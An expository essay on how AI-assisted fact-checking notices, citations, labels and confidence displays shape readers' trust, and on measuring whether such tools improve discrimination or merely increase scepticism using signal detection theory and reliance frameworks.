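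Suppose a tool puts warnings on 60% of the false claims it checks and 10% of the true ones. A checked claim with no warning then has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25, so an official who thought the claim 50% likely to be true can reasonably raise that to 69%. But if the tool checked only a tenth of the claims, most of those without warnings were never checked. The ratio for a claim without a warning then falls to 99/94, or about 1.05, which justifies raising 50% to only 51%. An official who assumes that the tool checked everything will trust the unmarked claims too much.

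A safer design labels every claim "checked, see findings", "checked, nothing found" or "not checked". Favourable and unfavourable findings should appear in the same type and position.

How prominently information is displayed can change people's impressions too. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw "high confidence" or "low confidence" in plain text below the answer, while others saw the same information in a more noticeable bubble. People who saw the bubble had a slightly worse impression of the chatbot (by 0.13 standard deviations), but their ratings of the answer's accuracy did not differ significantly. The plain version also had a "Learn more" link, so prominence may not explain the whole difference.

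Red and green already mean "stop" and "go" to most readers, though Warren and colleagues did not test colour. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Colouring only the doubtful findings would probably have the same two effects.

An overall score hides the reasons behind it. A score of 35 out of 100 could mean that the source contradicts the claim, or that the tool could not open the source. Most readers would take the score to mean "probably false" in both cases. An assessment tool should leave out the score and show every finding in the same colour. It can use symbols to show whether a check is complete, but not whether its result is good or bad.

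### Citations that nobody opens

Readers may trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they don't look at any of them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links, and others saw links chosen at random from the results for other people's questions.

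People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over a link to see its address, so participants may have read the cited pages even less often.

To get the relevant links, the researchers had ChatGPT write each answer, then ran a web search on it and displayed the top results. The links therefore raised trust even though ChatGPT had not used those pages and most participants never looked at them.

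It is less clear whether random links also raise trust. According to the paper's opening summary, they do, but the detailed results show that people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers cases where people had checked the random links. Trust averaged 7.55 in those cases and 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference that chance could explain. People who checked links gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

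Later research is more favourable to citations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which over-reliance was lower when answers listed sources. According to Warren and colleagues, participants who verified the sources became better at telling when to rely on the AI. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, source icons had little or no effect on what people thought of an answer. The findings are compatible if citations help people who read them and reassure some who don't.

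"3 sources found" is therefore a poor finding for an assessment tool to show. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred an excerpt from the source because it took less effort than opening a link. The tool can put the relevant passage from the trial report next to the memo's sentence, and mark any source it lists but has not compared with the claim.

### Labels that say "AI-generated"

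In experiments by Altay and Gilardi, AI labels lowered belief even in true headlines, which suggests that such labels can mislead. Later studies have produced different estimates of how strong the effect is.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people's attitudes changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

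*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), by contrast, found that labeling an article lowered its perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. The study used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most online panels. It also cites earlier experiments with conflicting results.

The two results may differ because of the wording. The phrase "expert AI model" praises the AI as well as disclosing it, and the praise could have cancelled any distrust. People may also judge a policy argument by its reasons but rely more on the author when they read a factual report. These experiments did not test either explanation directly.

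*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, explains why such tests need to pair both AI-generated and human-made images with both true and false claims, as its own experiment did. If every AI image illustrated a false claim, people who rejected anything with a label would look like good judges.

When designers have to disclose the use of AI, they should state what the AI did and include any other information the tool has. "AI-generated" alone is easier to mistake for an accusation than "An AI assistant wrote this sentence. The trial report contains the 12% figure."

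### Words or numbers for uncertainty

People differ widely in what they mean by "very confident", and percentages can be ambiguous too. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to words, but they disagreed about what a percentage measured. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others how much of the answer came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had "double-checked" the answer, so she would not need to.

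In the large experiment, people trusted answers labeled with percentages (85% or 30%) less than answers labeled "high confidence" or "low confidence". Lower trust is an improvement when the answer is wrong, so this result doesn't show that percentages are worse.

More troublingly, people rated high-confidence answers as more accurate than low-confidence ones (an average of 3.77 against 3.62 out of 5), even though the confidence level gave no information about which answers were right. The researchers had put high and low confidence on correct and incorrect answers alike. People also rated correct answers higher than incorrect ones by about the same amount (3.77 against 3.62), though both effects were small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust.

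An assessment tool can avoid most of this confusion by giving counts and stating what it counted. "The assistant gave 12% in four of ten repeat answers" leaves less room for interpretation than "40% confidence" or "low confidence". For a range, the tool can pair words with figures, as in "The effect is uncertain. The report gives a range of 1% to 23%."

### The order of evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people see independent evidence does not affect the conclusion, because likelihood ratios multiply to the same result in any order. If officials who see the favourable study first reach a different conclusion from those who see it last, and nothing else differs, the order has steered them.

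The order in which people learn about someone can affect their first impression. In a 1946 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a list of adjectives describing a person, starting with "intelligent" and ending with "envious". They formed a better opinion of the person than people who heard the same adjectives in reverse order. Judging a stranger is different from judging a trial, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a report to the official.

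Evidence has to appear in some order, and varying that order between readers only partly solves the problem of it swaying their judgement. If half the officials see the favourable evidence first and half see the unfavourable evidence first, the errors may cancel out across the department, but each official still gets a report whose order favours one side. Randomising the order is useful in tests, where designers can use it to measure how large the effect is.

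For everyday use, a designer can set the order of the studies before seeing the claim and display the rule, such as "oldest study first". Ordering studies by quality is also reasonable, but the designer should tell readers, because a study's position then indicates its quality. Facts that qualify each other should go in one sentence. "The report gives 12% for pupils who attended every session and 4% for all enrolled pupils" prevents the official from forming an opinion on the 12% before reaching the 4%.

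### Making people judge first

Timing matters most for tools that give advice. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a system's advice, usually by having them commit to their own judgement first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to the checklists and diagnostic pauses used in medicine and aviation.

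*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared different ways of timing AI advice. It analysed the choices of 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either made a choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. Another group had no AI help.

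| | No AI | Suggestion immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole choice correct, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost to the wrong suggestions. When the choice of replacement was also counted, over-reliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly.

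The method's reputation for being unpopular is based on fairly modest results. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They were also slightly less willing to use them often, but this difference was not significant. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a designer who goes by popularity could easily choose the most harmful version.

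Newer experiments give mixed results. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging the draft. Asking them about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though users considered it more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

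Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The methods were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can increase automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends.

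These results apply only indirectly to an assessment tool, because it gives no recommendation for the official to resist. Asking the official for an estimate before showing the report is still useful, because it makes the tool's findings less likely to shape the official's first opinion. A good question points to something the official needs to settle without hinting at the answer. "Which pupils does the 12% describe?" does this, whereas "What could be wrong with this figure?" hints that the figure is wrong.

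### On request, for every claim, or when the stakes are high

A designer also has to decide which claims should come with help.

| When help appears | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| On request | It doesn't interrupt people who have no use for it. | People who trust a false claim may never ask. |
| For every claim | Everyone sees the findings. | People stop reading them. |
| When the stakes are high | It saves effort for decisions that matter. | Readers may take the appearance of help as a warning. |

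When DeVerna and colleagues made help optional, about half the participants looked at nearly all the fact-checks and the other half looked at only a few. People were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines if they had opened the fact-check, even though ChatGPT had correctly called those headlines false. Opening a fact-check may not have caused the belief, since people may have opened it to confirm what they already thought. Either way, offering help on request did not get the readers who needed it to use it.

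A tool that offers help with every claim can overwhelm readers. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many alerts that they stop paying attention. If a memo had ten claims and the tool showed eight checks for each, an official would have 80 findings to read.

Offering help when the stakes are high matches what people say they want. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and entertainment. But only 39% gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking an answer, so designers should not expect people to ask for help whenever it matters.

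The tool should offer help based on the decision being made, not on how suspicious the claim looks. If help appeared only for doubtful claims, the official would reasonably treat it as a warning. To avoid being mistaken for one, the report can state why it appears: "This report appears for every figure in a ministerial briefing." For less important documents, a short status beside each claim is enough, with a link to the findings.

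### Nudges, boosts and hidden influence

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges, which change the setting in which people choose, from boosts, which build people's own skill. A tool that puts a favourable study at the top of the screen to make the official more optimistic is using a nudge, while one that teaches the official to ask which pupils a figure describes is giving a boost, and the official can use that question later without the tool.

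Every screen has some layout, so designers cannot avoid influencing people. Defenders of nudges conclude that designers may as well influence people for the better. However, a designer can choose a layout, such as "oldest study first", without knowing whether it will favour a claim. A designer who chooses a layout because it will make people doubt a particular claim must already have reached a verdict on that claim.

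Boosts avoid this problem but require more effort from people. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tests briefings on common misinformation strategies. Its preregistered experiment compared how believable people found true and false claims, and checked whether learning the strategies also made them doubt true ones. The title indicates a favourable overall conclusion.

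Guided practice has a weaker record. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a chatbot that guided people in three countries through five steps for checking an image and a claim. One American participant, asked to describe the image, replied, "I believe that was a good topic." People can complete an exercise without learning from it, and they may also lose skill while the help seems to be working. *Althea* (2026) cites a study in which persuasive conversations with an AI immediately improved people's accuracy, but four weeks later they had become worse at detecting false news on their own.

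Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a different test, defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. By this definition, a designer who chose a red banner because officials panic at red, and did not tell them, would be manipulating them. Steering is broader because it also includes accidental influence and influence that everyone can see. For example, an official may know that a banner is red and still overreact to it.

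Disclosure therefore helps but isn't enough. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces its persuasive effect. This suggests that some of the effect depends on people not knowing the chatbot's purpose. But people who learn its purpose might also discount accurate facts, so designers can't assume that disclosure leaves them with the right level of belief. A tool that needs to hide how it presents evidence fails the test proposed by Susser and colleagues, but a tool can pass by explaining its presentation and still steer readers.

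### When some steering might be justified

Suppose a patient is about to follow an AI answer about a drug. One of the wrong answers that Warren and colleagues wrote for their experiment gives the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. A calm list of findings might take two minutes to read, and the patient might skip it. A red warning could prevent serious harm, even if it made the patient more doubtful than the evidence justified. On this view, a designer who insisted on perfectly proportionate belief would be putting their principles ahead of the patient's health.

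A designer can warn patients to check a dose suggested by an AI without exaggerating the chance that it is wrong. If taking a wrong dose would do 100 times as much harm as a short delay, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. A patient who is 95% sure that the dose is right therefore still has a good reason to ask a pharmacist first. The notice can give that reason: "Check any dose with a pharmacist before taking it. A wrong dose of this drug can be dangerous." Because this advice applies to correct doses too, it doesn't suggest that this one is wrong.

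A department could similarly require someone to read the source of every figure before it goes to a minister. The tool would then show whether anyone had done so. An official with ten minutes before a meeting could leave out a figure whose source nobody has read, without having to decide whether the programme works.

Designers who choose whatever wording changes people's minds most could also make their tool less accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which instructing chatbots to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive. But when one version of GPT-4o was given that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

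A stronger warning may still be the least bad choice if the harm is severe, nobody can delay the action, and tests show that people ignore a proportionate notice. The designer should then describe it as a safety warning, use it only for that kind of decision, and count the people it scares away from correct advice. The memo about the reading programme does not meet these conditions, because the official can wait for a better figure.

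### A better notice for the memo

A designer in a hurry might put this above the memo's sentence, in white letters on red:

> **HIGH RISK: AI-GENERATED CONTENT**
> This claim may be inaccurate.
> Reliability score: 35/100. Sources found: 3.

The official can't tell from this notice what the tool found, what the score measures, or whether any of the three sources contains the figure. The second line would be equally true of almost any sentence in the memo. A more useful notice, in the same plain type as the rest of the page, would read:

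> **Findings on the 12% figure**
> The trial report gives 12% for pupils who attended every session (range 1% to 23%) and 4% for all enrolled pupils. The 4% may be due to chance.
> The AI assistant's answer limited the 12% to pupils who attended every session. The memo leaves out that limit.
> Not checked: who published the report, and whether other trials exist.
> These findings do not settle whether the programme works.
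> *This report appears for every figure in a ministerial briefing.*

The notice confirms the part of the claim that the report supports, and does so as plainly as it states the limit. It mentions AI only where the assistant's answer differs from the memo. The chat log and the ten repeat answers can go behind a link, because the official now has the trial report and no longer has to rely on the assistant for the figure.

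The new version takes longer to read, and a busy official may stop after the first line, so that line contains both percentages. It still puts 12% before 4%, because 12% is the memo's figure and the official is looking for it. A designer who worries about that choice can show half the officials the reverse order.

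## Measuring whether readers judge better or only believe less

The designer of the notice for the memo still has to find out whether such notices help. The test needs to count how many true claims, as well as false ones, officials accept with and without the notices, because a notice that made officials doubt everything would also reduce the number of false claims they accept. Signal detection theory gives researchers a way to combine the two counts.

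### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. Here, readers decide whether a claim is true. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that readers accept, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims they accept.

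The theory assumes that a reader has some sense of how likely each claim is to be true. True claims tend to seem more likely than false ones, but some false claims seem more likely than some true ones. The reader accepts any claim that seems likely enough to pass some threshold.

In the standard version, the feelings produced by true claims and by false claims each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and both curves have the same width. Suppose the average false claim sits at 0 and the average true claim at d′, measured in standard deviations, and that the reader's threshold is at t. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, then

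H = Φ(d′ − t) and F = Φ(−t)

The function z reverses Φ, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Applying it to both equations gives z(H) = d′ − t and z(F) = −t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The response bias c is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold, t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means readers accept true and false claims equally often. A negative c means they accept claims readily, and a positive c means they need a lot of persuading.

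### A worked comparison

Suppose three groups of officials judge the same claims. One group has no tool, one has tool A and one has tool B.

| | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (H) | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False claims accepted (F) | 60% | 37% | 40% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.55 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| Accuracy if half the claims are true | 60% | 61.5% | 70% |
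| Accuracy if 95% are true | 78% | 60% | 79% |

For the group with no tool, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.6) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55.

Officials with tool A are no better at telling true claims from false ones than officials with no tool; they are only more sceptical of both. A designer who counted only false claims would still choose tool A over tool B, because it blocks slightly more of them (63% against 60%).

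Subtracting F from H, as DeVerna and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because moving the threshold can change the gap between them even when d′ stays the same. By that measure, tool A seems to help, since the gap grows from 20 to 23 percentage points.

A tool's measured effect on accuracy also depends on the share of claims that are true. In a test where half the claims are true, tool A appears to raise accuracy slightly, but it does so only when fewer than about 53% of claims are true. Most people read far more true statements than false ones, and when 95% of claims are true, tool A lowers officials' accuracy by 18 percentage points.

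Accuracy can also mislead when nearly all claims are true, because an official who accepted everything would be right 95% of the time if 95% of claims were true. The choice between tools depends on how much harm each error does. In 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, officials without a tool reject 190 true claims and accept 30 false ones. With tool A, they reject 380 true claims and accept about 19 false ones, so the tool is worth using only if accepting a false claim does more than 16 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. Tool B is better than no tool regardless of that ratio, because officials who use it reject the same 190 true claims and accept only 20 false ones.

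These calculations assume that officials would accept the same percentages of true and false claims whatever the mix. In practice, people may become more or less willing to accept claims as they learn how many are false.

### Ratings instead of yes or no

Researchers learn more when readers rate each claim on a scale. Suppose officials with tool B rate 100 true and 100 false claims from 1 ("certainly false") to 4 ("certainly true"). Researchers can then treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold.

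| Count as accepted | True claims (H) | False claims (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ratings of 4 | 50% | 15% | 1.04 |
| Ratings of 3 or 4 | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Ratings of 2, 3 or 4 | 95% | 70% | 1.12 |

Plotting H against F for each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.76. If officials become more sceptical but no better at judging, the points move down the same curve, whereas better judgement moves the curve itself away from the diagonal, which represents guessing.

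### The dispute over misinformation games

Research on games that teach people to recognise misinformation shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player builds a following by spreading fake news with techniques such as emotional language and impersonation. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. The games' designers compare them to vaccines because exposure to a weakened dose of misinformation is meant to help players resist it later. Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing than before.

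*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of those studies with ROC curves. The data came from 17,867 people in eight groups that played one of the games and five control groups that played *Tetris* or no game. The table gives the average change from before to after, in standard deviations.

| | Games | Control | Difference |
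|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 (p = .61) |
| Scepticism towards all items | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41 (p = .01) |

Like tool A, the games made people more sceptical of everything. Their effect on discrimination is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference, so a modest benefit is possible.

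Some of the original analyses could not have revealed the problem because they left out the true items. In a 2020 study by Basol and colleagues, players rated 18 fake headlines and three true ones, but the published analysis covered only the fakes. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included the true headlines, they found that players had become more sceptical, but their ability to tell true headlines from fake ones had not changed significantly.

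The largest study showed a small gain in discrimination, but its true headlines were about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and the United Kingdom's departure from the European Union. Players had read about both for years and rated these headlines 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game, so a general increase in scepticism could hardly affect their ratings. The fake headlines were invented and obscure, which left players much more room to change their minds.

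The reason for the extra scepticism is unclear. Players may have started to demand more evidence before trusting a headline, or they may have learned to spot manipulative techniques and then found them in true news too, since respectable newspapers also use emotional language. Both changes produce the same H and F, so we cannot tell them apart from the response bias. An assessment tool could increase scepticism in the second way. If it teaches officials to notice missing sources, they will notice them under true claims too.

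The test itself may also have contributed, because people learn to answer "false" more often when a test contains few true items. This cannot explain the result for *Go Viral!*, which researchers tested with equal numbers of true and fake items. The control groups also saw the same mix of items as the players they were compared with, but their answers shifted less.

### Whether feedback solves the problem

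Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) responded to the criticism by testing a remedy in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In their first experiment, 191 people rated 12 social media posts, played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new posts. After rating each new post, a randomly chosen half learned whether it was real, whether they had rated it correctly and which technique it used. Everyone rated the original posts again a week later.

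People who had only played the game rated misinformation slightly lower than before (by 0.14 standard deviations) and real news about the same. Compared with theirs, the feedback group's ratings fell by a further 0.56 for misinformation and rose by 1.03 for real news. Both changes are large and in the right direction, and the result resembles tool B. However, only three of the 12 posts were real news, and people's ratings of those three were not very consistent.

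Four more experiments used surveys built into *Bad News* and a similar game. Leder and colleagues report that feedback improved discernment there too, mainly because players became better at recognising real news. They did not assign players to feedback at random, and their main measure was the difference between average ratings of real and fake news, which mixes discrimination with response bias. They also report confirming the results using signal detection theory.

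*Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) lists ROC results for three of those experiments. In the largest, with 2,558 players, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it, a change that chance could explain. Scepticism rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. The other two experiments, which had no control group, showed gains in discrimination of 0.06 (not significant) and 0.19. In the games themselves, feedback seems to have limited unnecessary doubt more than it improved discrimination.

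Seabrooke and colleagues also investigated the one study in which *Bad News* had clearly improved discrimination, by 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 people in India. Participants had rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so they may have improved only because the second set was easier. In the new test, 150 people of Indian nationality saw the same headlines, with the order of the sets reversed for half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly. The test was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30, but each set included only two true headlines, so it measured trust in true news only roughly.

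Both sides have a stake in the argument. Two members of Leder's team had run the 2019 study of *Bad News*, and two of the three researchers on the Indian test had written the critical reanalysis.

Larger analyses now apply the same theory to other kinds of training. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools individual participants' data from studies of prebunking, which prepares people for misinformation before they see it. Its main dataset covers 19,260 people, including 5,015 who received media literacy training but only 57 who received feedback alone. An extended dataset adds 1,466 people who received both inoculation and feedback, which makes it more useful for examining the dispute over games. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, preregistered a similar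 analysis that will also examine whether a headline's political slant matters. Their conference abstract gives no results.

This kind of feedback requires someone to know the correct answers, so a department would have to train officials on old claims it has since checked.

### Training analysts to recognise AI images

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can improve discrimination without increasing doubt. The researchers tested 32 analysts who worked for the United States government. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real photographs or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute session with an expert, and then judged 40 more. Half the analysts saw the two sets of images in one order, and the rest saw them in the opposite order.

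The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). On real images it rose by 14.2 points, though with a wide interval of 0.7 to 27.7. About half the images were real, so accuracy on AI-generated images must have risen by around 4 points. The analysts therefore did not improve just by calling more images fake. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, training raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5 points.

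The expert showed the analysts distorted hands, impossible shadows and garbled lettering, and warned them not to rely on any single clue. That warning may have helped them keep trusting real photographs, but Kamali and colleagues did not test it separately. Every analyst attended the session, so practice on the first 40 images could also explain part of the gain.

The analysts in the study had to decide only how each image was made, not whether anything said about it was true. Text also lacks visible clues like distorted hands.

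### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Signal detection theory can show that people are bad at telling good advice from bad, but not how well they could have done with the information they had. Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but nobody can follow that rule without already knowing the answer.

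*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. It defines the reliance level as the share of cases in which a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. It leaves out cases where the two agree, because following either one gives the same answer.

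Suppose an official and an assistant disagree about 100 yes-or-no claims, so exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant quotes a source in 60 cases and is right in 80% of them. It quotes nothing in the other 40 and is right in 30% of them. The official follows the assistant in 50 of the 60 cases with a quoted source and in 30 of the 40 without one. Within each group, whether the official follows the assistant is unrelated to whether the assistant is right.

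| Way of deciding | Cases following the assistant | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the assistant | 100 | 60 |
| Follow it only when it quotes a source | 60 | 76 |
| Best possible result when following it 80 times | 80 | 68 |
| What the official does | 80 | 58 |

The rational baseline is the score of the better of the two fixed policies, here 60 right answers. The rational benchmark is 76 right answers, the score the ideal decision-maker gets by following the assistant only when it quotes a source. The appropriate level of reliance is therefore 60%.

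The official gets 18 fewer answers right than the ideal decision-maker. Relying too much accounts for eight of these (76 − 68), because anyone who follows the assistant 80 times must follow it in 20 cases where it is probably wrong. The other ten (68 − 58) come from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 16 here. The official's reliance loss is 50% and discrimination loss is about 63%. They add up to more than 100% because the official would have done better by always following the assistant.

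Suppose a general warning about AI makes the official follow the assistant less often, in 38 of the first 60 cases and 22 of the other 40. The reliance level is now exactly right, at 60%, and the reliance loss is zero. But the official gets only about 54 answers right, four fewer than before, because the warning also discouraged reliance on good advice. Pointing out which answers quoted a source would have been more useful.

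Measuring how many right answers are lost also shows when over-reliance hardly matters. If the official and the assistant are equally accurate and nothing indicates which is right in a particular case, the official's level of reliance on the assistant doesn't change how many answers are right on average.

Although an assessment tool gives no advice, designers can use the benchmark to check whether the tool's findings are worth displaying. If an ideal reader would judge claims no better with the findings than without them, no wording can make the tool useful. To make this comparison, researchers need enough claims with known answers to estimate how often each finding appears with a true claim.

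### Asking people and AI separately

The best comparison for a tool may be a different way of organising the work. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

If all three judgements are independent, the procedure gives the right answer whenever at least two of the three are right. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 77%. Then the chance of a right answer is

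0.70 × 0.77 + 0.70 × 0.23 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.77 × 0.70 ≈ 0.81

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

The researchers applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines, by pairing up people who had judged the same cases without AI help. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. When the advice came with explanations, the procedure was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were barely better than guessing.

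People who received advice were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In the same situation, the second person in the tree reached the AI's answer independently 71% of the time. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, because people tended to find the same cases difficult. In those cases, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure did better than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

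It also needs more labour, since a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It is better suited to questions where both people can examine the evidence themselves, as when two dermatologists look at the same photograph. Two officials who have only the memo cannot judge independently whether a trial took place unless they are also given something to examine, such as the trial report or a tool's findings. The procedure ends in an answer, so a department could use it alongside an assessment tool but not build it into one.

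### When d′ and c mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that the curves for true and false claims have the same width. This assumption can fail if, for example, some true claims are famous and others obscure, while the false ones are all obscure. Suppose the average false claim is at 0 and the average true claim is at 1, but the curve for true claims is 1.5 times as wide. A reader with a threshold of 0 accepts about 75% of true claims (H) and 50% of false ones (F), which gives a d′ of 0.67. If a tool only makes the reader more sceptical, moving the threshold to 1, H falls to 50%, F falls to 16% and d′ rises to 1.00. Researchers would report better discrimination even though only the threshold had changed.

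Ratings help to detect this, because d′ should be about the same at every threshold if the widths are equal, as it is in the table of ratings for tool B. If d′ varies, researchers can use the area under the ROC curve, which does not require normal distributions or equal widths. When the rating scale has only a few levels, though, joining the points on the curve with straight lines slightly underestimates the area.

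The formula also cannot be used when a reader accepts every true claim or rejects every false one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With only two or three true items, as in several of the game studies, this correction can change a reader's score a lot.

The value of c depends on the claims in the test, so researchers should compare it only between groups that judged the same claims. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* about language models deciding whether to act, and the same formulas apply to people. Tool A's c of 0.04 therefore shows only that its users are more sceptical than the other two groups, not that they have the right amount of scepticism. When most claims are true, and accepting a false one does no more harm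 than rejecting a true one, the best value of c is well below zero.

Finally, the theory requires every claim to be either true or false. With an ambiguous claim like the memo's sentence, researchers need to state which reading they are testing, or they will count careful officials as wrong.

### A basic trial

A department that wants to test the notice for the memo could randomly assign officials to judge a set of claims with or without it. Both groups should judge the same claims, so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for an effect of the tool. A third group could see only a link to each source, to test whether the notice is any better than a link. Researchers can add sham tools and mirrored claims to test for steering.

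The claims should come from real AI answers that someone has since checked. The true ones should be about as unfamiliar as the false ones, unlike the headlines about the border wall. Researchers should settle the correct answers before they see any results, and should not choose claims because the tool works well on them.

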